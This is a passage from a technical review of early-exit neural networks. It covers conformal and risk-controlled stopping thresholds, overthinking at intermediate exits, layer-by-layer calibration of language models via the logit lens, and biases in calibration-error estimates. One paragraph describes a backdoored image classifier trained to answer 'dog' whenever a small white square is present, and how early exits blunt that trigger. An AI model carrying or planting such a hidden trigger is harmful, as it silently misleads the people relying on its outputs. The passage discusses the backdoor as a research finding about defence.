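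At the 2% limit, the probability difference saves more than half of the layers on summaries, while hidden-state similarity saves almost none, even though both have the same guarantee.

Using fewer layers can still require more computation. The probability difference requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. For summaries at the 2% limit, this more than doubles the number of operations in the part of the model that generates text. The model is still about twice as fast, because the next layer can start while the probabilities are being calculated.

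In the street photographs, the choice of score mattered most under strict limits. Jazbec and colleagues tried nine scores, pairing three measures of per-pixel confidence with three ways of summarising it across the image. When the loss of overlap was limited to 5%, the savings ranged from 34% to 37% depending on the score, but when it was limited to 1%, they ranged from 0% to 10%.

Calibration could still help save computation. Jazbec and colleagues use one threshold for all exits, which they name as a key limitation. A shared threshold works best when the same confidence means the same accuracy at every exit, and calibration helps ensure this. The guarantee would still hold as long as the operator used different held-out examples for calibration and for choosing the threshold.

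### Answers that later exits cannot bring back

The guarantees so far apply to the exit where the network stops. But sometimes a system has to act on an early answer while the network is still running, as when a fast-moving car cannot wait for the last layer. *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee that covers all exits at once.

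Each exit can give a prediction set, which is a list of the labels that are still plausible. Conformal prediction, a standard technique, can make the set at each exit contain the true label 95% of the time, but it treats the exits separately. The second exit may rule out "leopard" and the third may restore it, by which time the system may already have acted as if there were no leopard. Permanently excluding any label that an exit has ruled out would prevent this, but every additional exit would then be another chance to lose the true label. In experiments, the share of sets that contained the true label fell as the number of exits grew.

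The nested method aims for sets $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that can only shrink and that satisfy

$$P(y \in C_t \text{ for every exit } t) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

At each exit it compares two probabilities for every label. One, $p_l(y \mid x)$, is an average over many plausible settings of the exit's weights. The other uses a single random setting $W_l$. The method multiplies the ratios over all exits reached so far:

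$$R_t(y) = \prod_{l=1}^{t} \frac{p_l(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, W_l)} .$$

A label stays in the set as long as the product of its ratios across exits is at most $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 95% guarantee. Suppose "lion" has an average probability of 0.10 at the first exit and a probability of 0.02 under the random weights, for a ratio of 5. If the second exit gives 0.08 and 0.01, the ratio there is 8 and the product is 40, so "lion" is permanently removed from the set.

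The guarantee is exact if the random weights come from a distribution that already takes the true label of this input into account. The expected product for the true label then stays at 1, however many exits follow, and a theorem about such sequences says that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Of course, nobody knows the true label in advance. The usable version draws the weights from a distribution based on the training data alone, which makes the guarantee approximate. The probability of losing the true label at some exit is then at most

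$$\alpha + \sqrt{1 - e^{-D}} ,$$

where $D$ measures how much this one extra example would have changed the weight distributions, added up over the exits. The bound is demanding. With $D = 0.01$, it rises from 5% to 15%.

For image classification, the method replaces the distribution over weights with a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities and tunes a cut-off for each exit on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the sets of candidate labels never readmitted a label that an earlier exit had ruled out, and they usually contained the true label. However, they were up to about twice as large as ordinary sets, and they were largest at the first exits, where small sets are most useful to a system with little time.

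### What the limit does not cover

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. Even when they do, a small loss relative to the full model does not mean that the answers are good. Jazbec and colleagues retrained their street-scene network on images from a video game, GTA5, and the result was a poor network whose last exit was hardly better than its first. Because stopping early made so little difference, the guarantee held under a limit of 5% even though every image left at the first of the four exits, for a saving of 75%.

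Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, study prompts that may contain wrong examples or misleading passages. Such material does more damage in later layers, which makes the full model's answer a bad standard, so they limit the loss relative to the answer the model gives without the added material. If no layer is confident enough, the system returns that answer. The average loss stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. Because the loss in this setting did not fall steadily as the threshold rose, they used the search method of Schuster and colleagues, but they rescaled negative losses instead of setting them to zero. This change reduced the number of layers by an average of 53% at a limit of 5% on eight of the tasks. They warn that the method gives no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts.

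A system that defers to a person needs a limit on the errors among the answers it keeps. *SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each exit with this aim. Such a limit is harder to guarantee, because the error rate among accepted answers can rise with the threshold if more right answers than wrong ones drop out. Angelopoulos shows that, for a simple threshold rule, the error rate may exceed the limit $\alpha$ by up to

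$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1} .$$

Here $K$ is the most places the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when one example is left out. For a limit of 5%, about 1,000 examples and an average $K$ of 10, the excess is at most 1.9 percentage points. A score that ranks right answers well above wrong ones keeps $K$ small. A poor score can therefore weaken the guarantee for this kind of limit as well as reduce the savings.

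A network can also meet a limit on average loss while its losses are concentrated in one kind of input. If one photograph in ten is taken at night, a network could lose 50 points of accuracy on night photographs and nothing on the rest, and still meet an average limit of 5 points. Early exits make this problem worse because inputs that run through all the layers have no loss by definition. If half of all inputs do so, the other half can lose an average of 10 points under the same limit.

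Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, observed this effect in a related problem, where a language model reads a long document in pieces and stops once it can answer a question. They set a limit of 10% on the share of questions that the model would get right after reading the whole document but wrong after stopping early. When the limit applied to all questions together, the overall share was acceptable, but it tended to exceed 10% among the questions where the model stopped early. They then required the limit to hold at every possible stopping point, among all questions answered by that point. This brought the share among early stops below 10%, and the model read further before answering. They note that a useful guarantee for each individual input is impossible without unrealistic assumptions about the data.

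## How confidence at intermediate layers differs from confidence at the output

It is not yet clear whether intermediate classifiers' confidence is worse calibrated than the last layer's, as the case for calibrating them assumes. Contrary to this assumption, Mofakhami and colleagues found that calibration error rose with depth in an MSDNet. Meronen and colleagues report averages, which do not show which exits cause the error. Studies are also hard to compare because they do not all test confidence against the same event.

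### Three events that confidence can predict

Let $\hat y_l$ be the answer at layer $l$, $\hat y_L$ the final answer and $y$ the true one. A confidence score at layer $l$ could estimate any of these probabilities:

$$P(\hat y_l = y), \qquad P(\hat y_l = \hat y_L), \qquad P(\hat y_L = y).$$

They are the chance that this layer's answer is right, the chance that it matches the final answer, and the chance that the final answer is right. An invented test of one exit on 100 images shows how far apart they can be:

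| Result | Images | Exit is right | Exit matches last layer | Last layer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the exit right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the last layer right | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 69 | 80 |

If the last layer is right on 80% of images and the exit is right on 65%, a score of 0.80 for every image would be perfectly calibrated for the last layer but 15 points too high for the exit.

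A gate has good reason to stop if the exit's answer is probably right, whatever the later layers would do. It also has good reason to stop if that answer probably matches the final one, even if both are wrong, because running more layers probably wouldn't change the answer. A high chance that the *last* layer is right is not a reason to stop, and for the 20 images that only the last layer gets right, it is a reason to continue. That chance matters after all layers have run, when the system can still defer the answer to a larger model or a person.

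The second and third probabilities together do put a floor under the first:

$$P(\hat y_l = y) \;\ge\; P(\hat y_l = \hat y_L) + P(\hat y_L = y) - 1 .$$

If an exit matches the last layer on 95% of inputs and the last layer is right on 90%, the exit is right on at least 85%. In the table, this lower bound is only 49%, well below the actual accuracy of 65%, so the bound is useful mainly when the agreement rate and the last layer's accuracy are both high.

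### Right at an early exit, wrong at the last layer

The intermediate answer is sometimes better than the final one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added six intermediate classifiers to ordinary image networks, at about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the full computation. In one version of the experiment, they froze the original network and trained only the new classifiers, so the final answers stayed unchanged.

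Kaya and colleagues' main example is a frozen VGG-16, an older image network, which classifies 59% of the TinyImageNet test images correctly. At least one of its seven classifiers is right on 75% of the images. On the remaining 16% between these two figures, an earlier exit was right and the last layer was wrong, and these images make up about two fifths of the network's errors. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of "overthinking", and they call the computation a network does after it has already reached the right answer the wasteful effect. Over all their networks, the gap was 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on TinyImageNet. In the worst case, an earlier exit had been right on half of the errors.

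For 46 images, only the first exit gave the correct classification. Maps of some of these images show which parts influenced the answers. For a photograph of a banana, the first exit's answer depended mostly on the overall shape. The final classifier relied on details such as the exposed top of the fruit and misclassified the image as "ice cream".

The 75% figure overstates what a gate could gain, though. It counts an image if any of seven classifiers is right, so adding a classifier can only raise the total, even if that classifier guesses. If three exits each choose at random between "tiger" and "leopard", at least one of them will be right seven times out of eight.

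The confidence scores suggest that many of the lost answers were of this kind. Right answers that later layers changed to wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other right answers. Most of these images therefore fall below any reasonable threshold and go on to the later layers. If answers with a confidence of 0.3 are right 30% of the time, the confidence is accurate, and a gate that accepted them would return mostly wrong answers. With the frozen VGG, confidence-based early exits raised accuracy from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, recovering about 2 of the 16 points.

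Early exiting recovered far more in a network that an attacker had tampered with. Kaya and colleagues used a VGG trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On such images, the fourth exit was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the last layer 12%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the early-exit version classified 84% of them correctly, because the attack caused its errors in the last third of the network and many images had already received a confident, correct answer at an earlier exit.

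Intermediate answers can also be useful after the last layer has run. For each image, Kaya and colleagues add up how far the final class probabilities differ from those at each exit:

$$\text{confusion}(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{c} \bigl|\, p^{\text{final}}_c(x) - p^{\,i}_c(x) \,\bigr| .$$

Among the VGG's wrong final answers, 5.5% had a lower confusion score, which measures disagreement between exits, than the average right answer, while 24% had a higher final confidence than the average right answer. This suggests that disagreement between exits can expose errors that aren't apparent from the final confidence. The comparison is imperfect because the share of right answers with below-average confusion may differ from the share with above-average confidence. Computing the confusion score requires the last layer's output, so the score can be used to decide when to defer but not when to stop early.

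### Better on average, worse for many images

*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same instability in networks whose exits had been trained together with the rest of the network. The paper focuses on systems that have no gate and may have to act on the latest answer at any time, like the fast-moving car in the previous section. Such a system should not give worse answers when it has more time.

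In an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy and the average probability of the true class both rose at every exit, but the probability for individual images changed much less steadily. For one of ten randomly chosen images, the probability of the true class was about 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

To measure this, Jazbec and colleagues take the largest drop in the true class's probability between any exit $m$ and any later exit $m'$:

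$$\text{drop}(x) = \max_{m' > m}\; \max\bigl(p_m(y \mid x) - p_{m'}(y \mid x),\; 0\bigr).$$

The drop was at least 0.5 for about a quarter of the images. The next table, calculated from their results for MSDNet, looks only at whether the answers were right:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at some exit, wrong at a later one | 8.2% | 29.2% | 15.1% |
| Right at some exit and at all later ones | 88.2% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
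| Wrong at every exit | 3.6% | 12.6% | 20.4% |

The first row includes images that an even later exit gets right again. The 13-point gap that Kaya and colleagues report for CIFAR-100 covers only final errors, so it is not directly comparable with that row.

Jazbec and colleagues tested whether calibration could prevent such losses, using temperature scaling, the Laplace approximation and an average over five separately trained networks. All three lowered the ECE and made the drops in probability somewhat smaller, but none did as well as a method designed for the purpose. Temperature scaling, for instance, does not change the answer at any exit.

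Their own method multiplies the raw scores from all exits reached so far, after setting negative ones to zero:

$$p_m(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{m} \max\bigl(z_i(y),\, 0\bigr)^{w_i},$$

with larger weights $w_i$ for later exits. A class with a negative score at one exit has probability zero from then on, much as in the nested prediction sets of the previous section. On CIFAR-100, the share of images that lost a right answer fell from 29% to 13%, with no loss of average accuracy. However, the share that no exit got right rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, so the network also found fewer right answers in the first place. Confidence at the first exits became far too low, because many classes still have a positive score there. For a system without a gate this does little harm. A gate with one threshold for all exits would hardly ever stop at the early ones.

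Jazbec and colleagues also ran the analysis without labels, by tracking the probability that each exit gives to the network's final answer. They treat this probability as a measure of how closely an exit approximates the full network. Researchers studying language models use a similar score for a different purpose.

### Reading a language model layer by layer

Most language models have no intermediate classifiers, but researchers can read their hidden states without training any. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state and passes on the sum. The states at all layers are therefore lists of the same length, and the matrix that turns the last one into raw scores for the next token also fits the earlier ones. This technique, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the logit lens:

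$$z_l = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l), \qquad p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(z_l).$$

$h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before $W_U$. At the last layer, the result is the model's actual output. At earlier layers, it shows what the output would be if the remaining layers left $h_l$ unchanged. The model was not trained to give answers at those earlier layers, whereas the classifiers in an MSDNet were trained to give answers at their own exits.

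*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applied the logit lens to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that the model answers with one of four letters. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on the humanities questions stayed near the chance level of 25% until layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose after layer 25, peaked around layer 28 and fell again up to the last layer, layer 31. Between layers 28 and 31, calibration therefore improved while accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B behaved similarly. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) found the same late improvement in three instruction-tuned models that judged whether news was fake.

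This is good evidence that confidence can be less reliable at intermediate layers than at the output. At layer 28 of Phi-2, the answers are about as accurate as the final ones, but the confidence is too high for that accuracy. Joshi and colleagues warn against relying on intermediate layers for this reason. Stopping early would have saved little computation anyway. Stopping right after layer 26 skips only the last five of 32 layers, about 16%, and before layer 22 the lens's answers are too poor to return.

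The study measures the ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Both depend on the level of confidence, so they don't show whether such a layer is also worse at *ranking* its answers. If layer 28 only exaggerates its probabilities, a separate temperature for that layer would remove most of the calibration error.

Some of the results point that way. Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which the last three layers move the hidden state:

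$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=29}^{31} \frac{h_l - h_{l-1}}{\lVert h_l - h_{l-1}\rVert} .$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the hidden state lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. So at least part of the correction is a simple, general shift that does not require more question-specific computation in the last layers. However, the direction from Phi-2 did not work on Mistral or Llama-2. The correction phase was also clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose more gradually, which makes it hard to separate a late change in confidence from a change in the answers.

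### Languages in which the output is the worse guide

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested eight families of language models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. At the output, Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages. Measured layer by layer, calibration in English improved steadily up to the output. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and from layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model, and then worsened towards the output.

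The result does not mean that a model should stop at layer 24 in those languages. Zhou and colleagues first run the whole model to get its final answer. They then look up the probability that each earlier layer gave to that answer,

$$\mathrm{Conf}_l(x) = p_l(\hat y_L \mid x),$$

and compare it with whether the *final* answer is right. This is the third of the three events. Suppose that layer 24 gives option C a probability of 0.50 and option B 0.35, and that the model finally answers B. The score for layer 24 is then 0.35. A gate at layer 24 would see C with 0.50, and would have no way of telling that B was going to win.

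The method can be used to decide whether to defer a finished answer, since all the layers have run by then. Zhou and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the layers on held-out questions. The final answers are the same in every row, so the accuracy is too.

| Source of the confidence | Llama 3: ECE | AUROC | Aya: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
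| Average of all layers better calibrated than the output | 11.8% | 0.74 | 13.1% | 0.69 |
| The same, with layers chosen for each language | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |

Using intermediate layers cuts the ECE by half or more in both models. In Llama 3, the confidence score also becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while in Aya it separates them about as well as before.

Aya's result could have a simple explanation. The model's average confidence at the output was 77%, but only 49% of its answers were right. In the early layers, the final answer has hardly any probability. As the average rises to 77%, it has to pass 49%, and a layer near that point will tend to have a low ECE whether or not it contains better information about errors. In an extreme case, Llama 3 solved only 18% of school mathematics problems in Bengali. With the top token's lead over the runner-up as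 the confidence score, the ECE was 66.0% at the output and 1.6% at layer 23. Giving every answer a score of 0.18 would lower the ECE even further, although it would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Llama 3's multiple-choice results need a different explanation. Its average confidence at the output was 36%, below its accuracy of 43%, yet using intermediate layers improved the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74. With Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters, choosing layers for each language raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79. The intermediate layers must therefore hold information about whether the final answer is correct that the output's confidence lacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, and that the last layers, shaped by mostly English training, distort the confidence in other languages. They say this interpretation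 fits the pattern, but they did not test it directly.

*LLM Microscope* (2025) supports the more general point. It trained classifiers on features of the model's layers, such as the entropy of their predictions, to predict whether a generated answer was correct. Classifiers that used the layers before the final one did better than those that used only the final layer. Some of this advantage may come from having many more layers to draw on, and the most important single features came from the final layer.

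On English questions, both layer-by-layer studies find that the last layers bring confidence closer to accuracy. The temporary overconfidence in Phi-2 does not appear in the English results of Zhou and colleagues, but they score a different answer at each layer, so there is little reason to expect curves of the same shape.

### Where post-training changes the confidence

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training usually makes a model overconfident. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report in *BaseCal* that post-trained models typically have less reliable confidence.

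*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layers where this happens. It compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on the same MMLU questions, using the logit lens to get the probabilities of the answer options at every layer. The difference between the two versions' probabilities at layer $l$ was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_l$, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

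When both versions finally gave the same answer, their layers barely differed, but the post-trained version was more confident at the output. When the final answers differed, the versions were still nearly identical in the early layers and then separated abruptly at one intermediate layer. Luo and colleagues locate this layer for each question as the one with the largest increase in divergence:

$$l^* = \arg\max_l \,(d_l - d_{l-1}).$$

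These two patterns affect early exits differently. In the first, much of the excess confidence seems to arise near the output, so a gate that uses an earlier layer might avoid some of it. In the second, every exit after $l^*$ uses a hidden state that has already changed. Luo and colleagues did not test early exits, because they correct only the final confidence.

Their correction is a single temperature, fitted without any labelled questions. One part of the fitting matches the post-trained version's final probabilities to those of the pretrained version. This makes little sense when the versions disagree, so another part matches how the score of the chosen answer develops from layer $l^*$ onwards. If $v_l$ is the raw score of the predicted token at layer $l$, they calculate

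$$q_l = \frac{e^{v_l}}{\sum_{j \ge l^*} e^{v_j}}, \qquad S = -\sum_{l \ge l^*} q_l \log q_l .$$

On MMLU, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 from 10.8% to 2.9%. Ordinary temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 1.5%. Without the second part of the fitting, the method reduced the ECE only to 10.3%.

Luo and colleagues' explanation of this second part is less convincing than the result. Post-trained models have a low $S$ on the questions where they are most confident. The researchers conclude that these models settle on an answer early and stay equally confident in it through the remaining layers. But equal scores give a *high* $S$. Three layers with scores of 10, 10 and 10 have an $S$ of 1.10, while scores of 5, 10 and 20 have an $S$ close to zero. A low $S$ therefore fits a late jump in the score better than an early commitment. Larger raw scores alone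 can also lower $S$, and they increase the final confidence as well. In that case, matching $S$ to the pretrained version would be another way to find how far to scale the scores down.

### What changes with the way of reading a layer

*Calibration Bottleneck* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) found yet another pattern in image networks. Wang and Zhang froze several networks trained on CIFAR-100, trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at various depths, and fitted a temperature to each classifier. After this scaling, ECE fell with depth at first and then rose sharply in the last few layers. In an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy was almost the same at the 15th and 17th layers, but ECE after scaling was much higher at the 17th. Wang and Zhang attribute this to compression in the last layers, which discard image details that are not needed to identify the class but would, in their view, have helped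 to tell how certain the answer is.

This is the reverse of the late correction in Phi-2. To explain this, Joshi and colleagues point to the different architectures and to their use of the logit lens, whereas Wang and Zhang trained new classifiers. Wang and Zhang also took their measurements after temperature scaling, while those for Phi-2 were taken before it. A layer can be badly overconfident and still be easy to correct with a temperature, so both patterns could occur in the same network.

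Confidence measured with the logit lens can also depend on whether the hidden state is rescaled before it is multiplied by the output matrix. If a hidden state doubles in length, LayerNorm cancels the change almost exactly. Without LayerNorm, all the raw scores double, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Joshi and colleagues include the rescaling, but the formulas that Zhou and colleagues and Luo and colleagues give for intermediate layers multiply the hidden state directly by the output matrix. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, so without rescaling, some of the increase in confidence from layer to layer could come from length alone.

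A middle layer's answer and confidence also depend on which tokens are counted. Suppose the layer gives the word "the" a probability of 0.30, and the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.04, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02. The study of Phi-2 counts the whole vocabulary, so the layer's answer would be "the", which is wrong, with a confidence of 0.30. The comparison of pretrained and post-trained models counts only the four letters, so the same hidden state would give the answer B with a confidence of 0.50.

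| Study | How it reads a layer | Event it tests | ECE towards the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mofakhami and colleagues, MSDNet | Exits trained with the network | This exit's answer is right | Rises |
| Wang and Zhang, image networks | New linear classifiers, after temperature scaling | This layer's answer is right | Rises |
| Joshi and colleagues, English | Logit lens, whole vocabulary | This layer's answer is right | Rises, then falls |
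| Zhou and colleagues, English | Logit lens, final answer only | The final answer is right | Falls |
| Zhou and colleagues, most other languages | Logit lens, final answer only | The final answer is right | Falls, then rises |

The results vary too much to support a general rule about whether an exit is more or less overconfident than the output. For image networks, the evidence that individual answers are unstable is stronger. This instability appears in both frozen and jointly trained networks, and rescaling the confidence cannot remove it because it concerns which answers are right. How confidence changes with depth has to be measured for each network, using the same score and the same way of reading the layer that the gate will use.

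## What calibration measures reveal about a gate

A low expected calibration error (ECE) at every exit of a network, say 0.03 or less, does not show that the gate is safe. ECE is an average over all inputs, but the gate accepts only answers whose confidence is above its threshold, and those answers can be wrong far more often than their confidence implies.

### Two classifiers with low calibration errors

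A classifier can report the same confidence for every input and still have an ECE of zero. If that confidence is 0.75, a gate with a threshold of 0.75 or less accepts all of its answers and a gate with a higher threshold accepts none, so the operator has to choose between an error rate of 25% and no answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats.

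Another classifier has two levels of confidence:

| Inputs | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap × share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 558 | 0.93 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 240 | 0.60 | 0 × 0.4 = 0 |

The classifier's ECE is 0.03, a sixth of what Meronen and colleagues measured for the plain MSDNet on CIFAR-100. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the 600 confident answers. Their confidence implies that 12 of them (2%) are wrong, but 42 (7%) are. The ECE is smaller than this gap because it also averages in the 400 inputs that the gate rejects, whose confidence is accurate.

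The ECE does put a limit on the problem. If the gate accepts a share $a$ of all inputs, then among the accepted answers

$$|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}| \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{a} ,$$

because the gaps at the accepted confidence levels are part of the sum that makes up the ECE. In the example, the limit is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, which is exactly the gap. For a strict gate that accepts only 10% of inputs, the same ECE allows a gap of 30 percentage points.

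ECE as defined so far also measures calibration only for the top answer. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else on a long list. The 10% needs to be accurate too, both for a doctor and for a gate that refers patients because of it. Kubaty and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, a perfectly calibrated top answer puts no limit on how wrong the other probabilities can be. Those errors can affect a gate that uses entropy, like BranchyNet's, because entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all the classes.

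### Later exits receive what earlier exits held back

In an early-exit network, the gate itself changes which inputs each classifier has to answer. The first exit sees everything, but the second sees only the inputs on which the first was not confident enough. Suppose the second exit gives 500 held-out images a confidence of 0.90, and the first exit would already have let 300 of them go:

| | Images | Right at the second exit | Accuracy |
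|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the first exit | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Reach the second exit | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The second exit is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level when measured on all 500 images, with 10% of its answers wrong. In use, it answers only the 200 harder images, and 22% of those answers are wrong.

*CalexNet* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2025) addresses this mismatch in networks that have exits added after training. It gives each class its own threshold at each exit, chosen so that the exit's answers for that class are right nearly as often as the full network's. It sets these thresholds using only the validation images that earlier exits would have passed on, because including the easy images would make the exit look more accurate than it is. An operator therefore has to set the thresholds in order, starting at the first exit, and start again whenever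 an early threshold changes.

It also leaves fewer images to work with. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, each group has about 500 validation images, but only 200 to 300 remain after the first exit. With loose thresholds or easy data, the share of training images that would reach the later exits can fall to about 10%. The complete method matched or outperformed three earlier methods for the same computation. However, Aperstein and Apartsin attribute most of the gain to training the exits to imitate the full network's probabilities, so the results are only weak evidence that correcting the thresholds helps.

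Calibration can survive selection, but it fails here because the second exit gives the 200 harder images the same confidence as the 300 easy ones. If the second exit used whatever made the first exit less confident, it could report 0.98 for the easy images and 0.78 for the harder ones, and both figures would stay accurate whichever images reached it. This is another benefit of the structure that Kubaty and colleagues call for, in which later exits split the groups formed by earlier ones without mixing them.

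The same effect can undo a statistical guarantee. In *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, Habib and Shihab (2026) consider exits that return prediction sets, the lists of plausible labels described earlier. With four exits, their counterexample works as follows. The true label is always "tiger". Each exit returns only "leopard" on its own separate 5% of inputs and both labels on the rest, so each exit's sets contain the true label 95% of the time. But a system that stops at the first single-label set answers "leopard" on all four portions, so it is wrong on 20% of inputs. With $L$ exits that each miss the true label at a rate $\alpha$, the error rate can reach $L\alpha$.

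Their solution is to set one threshold for the whole sequence. Each label gets a score of $-\log p$ at every exit, which is high when the label is improbable, and keeps its highest score so far. On $n$ held-out examples, the method records the highest score that the *true* label has at any exit. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these values, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

A label leaves the set permanently once its highest score passes the threshold, so the set never grows from one exit to the next. The set at the last exit contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Every earlier set includes that last set, so the guarantee holds wherever the system stops.

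Habib and Shihab tested this on four language tasks with two versions of BERT, aiming for sets that contain the true label 90% of the time:

| Method | Sets with the true label | Labels per set | Time, relative to the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold at each exit | 81.4% | 1.22 | 51% |
| Allowed error divided among the exits | 95.4% | 1.71 | 79% |
| Nested sets of Jazbec and colleagues | 91.1% | 1.54 | 76% |
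| One threshold for the whole sequence | 90.1% | 1.41 | 71% |

Ignoring the selection effect caused a loss of nearly nine percentage points. The corrected sets are less useful than their average size suggests, because six of the eight task-model combinations have only two possible labels, and a set containing both does not narrow the choice.

Dividing the allowed error among the exits also works, but it needs many examples. With 100 held-out images, 12 exits and an allowed error of 10%, each exit may err on 0.83% of inputs. The threshold would then be the 101st smallest of 100 values, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every label. On CIFAR-100 with 100 held-out images, the single threshold gave an average of 3.02 labels with 4 exits and 3.11 with 24.

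### Two biases in the estimate

So far we have treated the true ECE as known, but in practice an operator has to estimate it from a sample. The usual binned estimate can be too high or too low.

Binning can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose the bin from 0.90 to 1.00 holds 100 answers with confidence 0.91, all of them right, and 100 answers with confidence 0.99, of which 90 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 accepts only the second group, which has an error rate of 10% rather than the 1% its confidence implies. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also recalibrated an image network on ImageNet and measured its calibration error on 25,000 other images. The error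 was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, and at least twice that with more bins. The published figures therefore understate the calibration error of methods that produce a continuous range of confidences, such as temperature scaling.

Small samples have the opposite effect, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as calibration error and add up across bins. If 25 answers fall into a bin where both confidence and accuracy are truly 0.80, the measured accuracy typically differs from 0.80 by about 0.06. With 2,500 answers, it typically differs by about 0.006. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidence scores of a 110-layer ResNet. In samples of 200 predictions, the error measured with the standard 15 bins was consistently large, although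 the true error was zero. The bias is worst for well-calibrated classifiers, which are what calibration methods are supposed to produce.

More bins reduce the first problem and make the second worse. Researchers have proposed several corrections:

- **Bins with equal numbers of predictions.** The standard bins have equal width, and on easy data most predictions fall into the top one. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave a smaller bias in all of their realistic simulations.
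- **A sweep over the number of bins.** Accuracy should rise with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues increase the number of bins for as long as each bin is at least as accurate as the one below it, and use the last number that passes.
- **Subtracting the expected noise.** Kumar and colleagues analyse an estimator from weather forecasting, which works with squared gaps. For a bin with $n_b$ predictions, confidence $s$ and measured accuracy $\hat y$, it replaces $(s-\hat y)^2$ by

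$$(s-\hat y)^2 - \frac{\hat y\,(1-\hat y)}{n_b-1} .$$

If a bin holds 25 predictions with a confidence of 0.80 and 22 are right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0064. The correction subtracts 0.0044 of this as probable noise. A single bin's result can be negative, which lets chance errors cancel across bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples required then grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins.

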